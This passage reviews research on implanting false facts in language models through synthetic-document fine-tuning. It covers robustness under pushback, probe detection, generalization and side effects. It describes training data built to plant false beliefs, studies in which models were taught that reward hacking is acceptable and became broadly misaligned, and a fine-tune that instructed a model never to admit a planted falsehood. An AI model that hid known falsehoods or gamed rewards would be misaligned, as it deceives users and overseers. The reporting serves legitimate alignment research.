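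Facts taught this way also held up better under challenge than the facts edited into Llama-2, which the model stopped stating when users expressed doubt. The models' answers mostly stayed consistent with the taught facts when Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against the fact for four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B. The least plausible facts were again the exception. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but marked it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text.

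In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found similar resistance in Qwen3-8B. They compared models trained on documents about one fact with a single model trained to accept whatever fact its prompt contained. The models trained on one fact kept to it more often when a user pushed back.

Slocum and colleagues used probes to check whether the models represented the implanted facts as true. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified them as true. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, detected most of them. It missed only the most plausible ones, which all concerned recent events. The difference it found may come from the style of the synthetic documents, so it doesn't prove that the models treat those facts as false.

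Other studies found that implanted facts had less influence on related answers. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed answers to closely related questions, but not to loosely related ones, and had no effect on practical tasks. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to measure how strongly Llama-3 models represented related statements as true. In the 3-billion-parameter model, statements that should have become more likely did so for all three false facts tested. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this happened clearly for only one, although the probe showed that the model had learned all three facts.

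Several differences between the studies could explain this. Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model and judged its replies instead of its hidden states. The documents about farming and medicine were also meant to change the model's attitude to a subject, which may work differently from teaching it a fact such as a temperature.

Existing associations can also limit the effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that describe reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then spoke favorably of it, but when later training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned, behaving badly in other situations too. Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents could predictably steer the effects of later training when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. A change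 of chief executive has to override an old association, unlike an invented capital.

Training on many documents about a single fact has side effects. Slocum and colleagues found that the model could start mentioning the fact when answering only distantly related questions. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did starting each document with a special tag. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on one false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, though their scores on three general benchmarks did not change.

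*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured a related effect, using a probe to estimate the probability that simple statements were true and comparing the average for true statements with the average for false ones. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the difference fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false facts. Training on ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged, but training on math problems lowered it to 0.75, so the falsehood of the training facts can't be the only cause of the drop.

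Teaching a model something that contradicts its earlier knowledge may also affect its behavior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used 12 recent news events for which a model strongly preferred the true outcome, and fine-tuned the model to give a false one. This led to misaligned behavior beyond those events. *Knowingly Wrong* argues that a true update would look just like a false fact to a model trained on older information. But the training data also included an instruction never to admit that the outcome was false. An ordinary update would not include this instruction, which may have caused some of the misaligned behavior.
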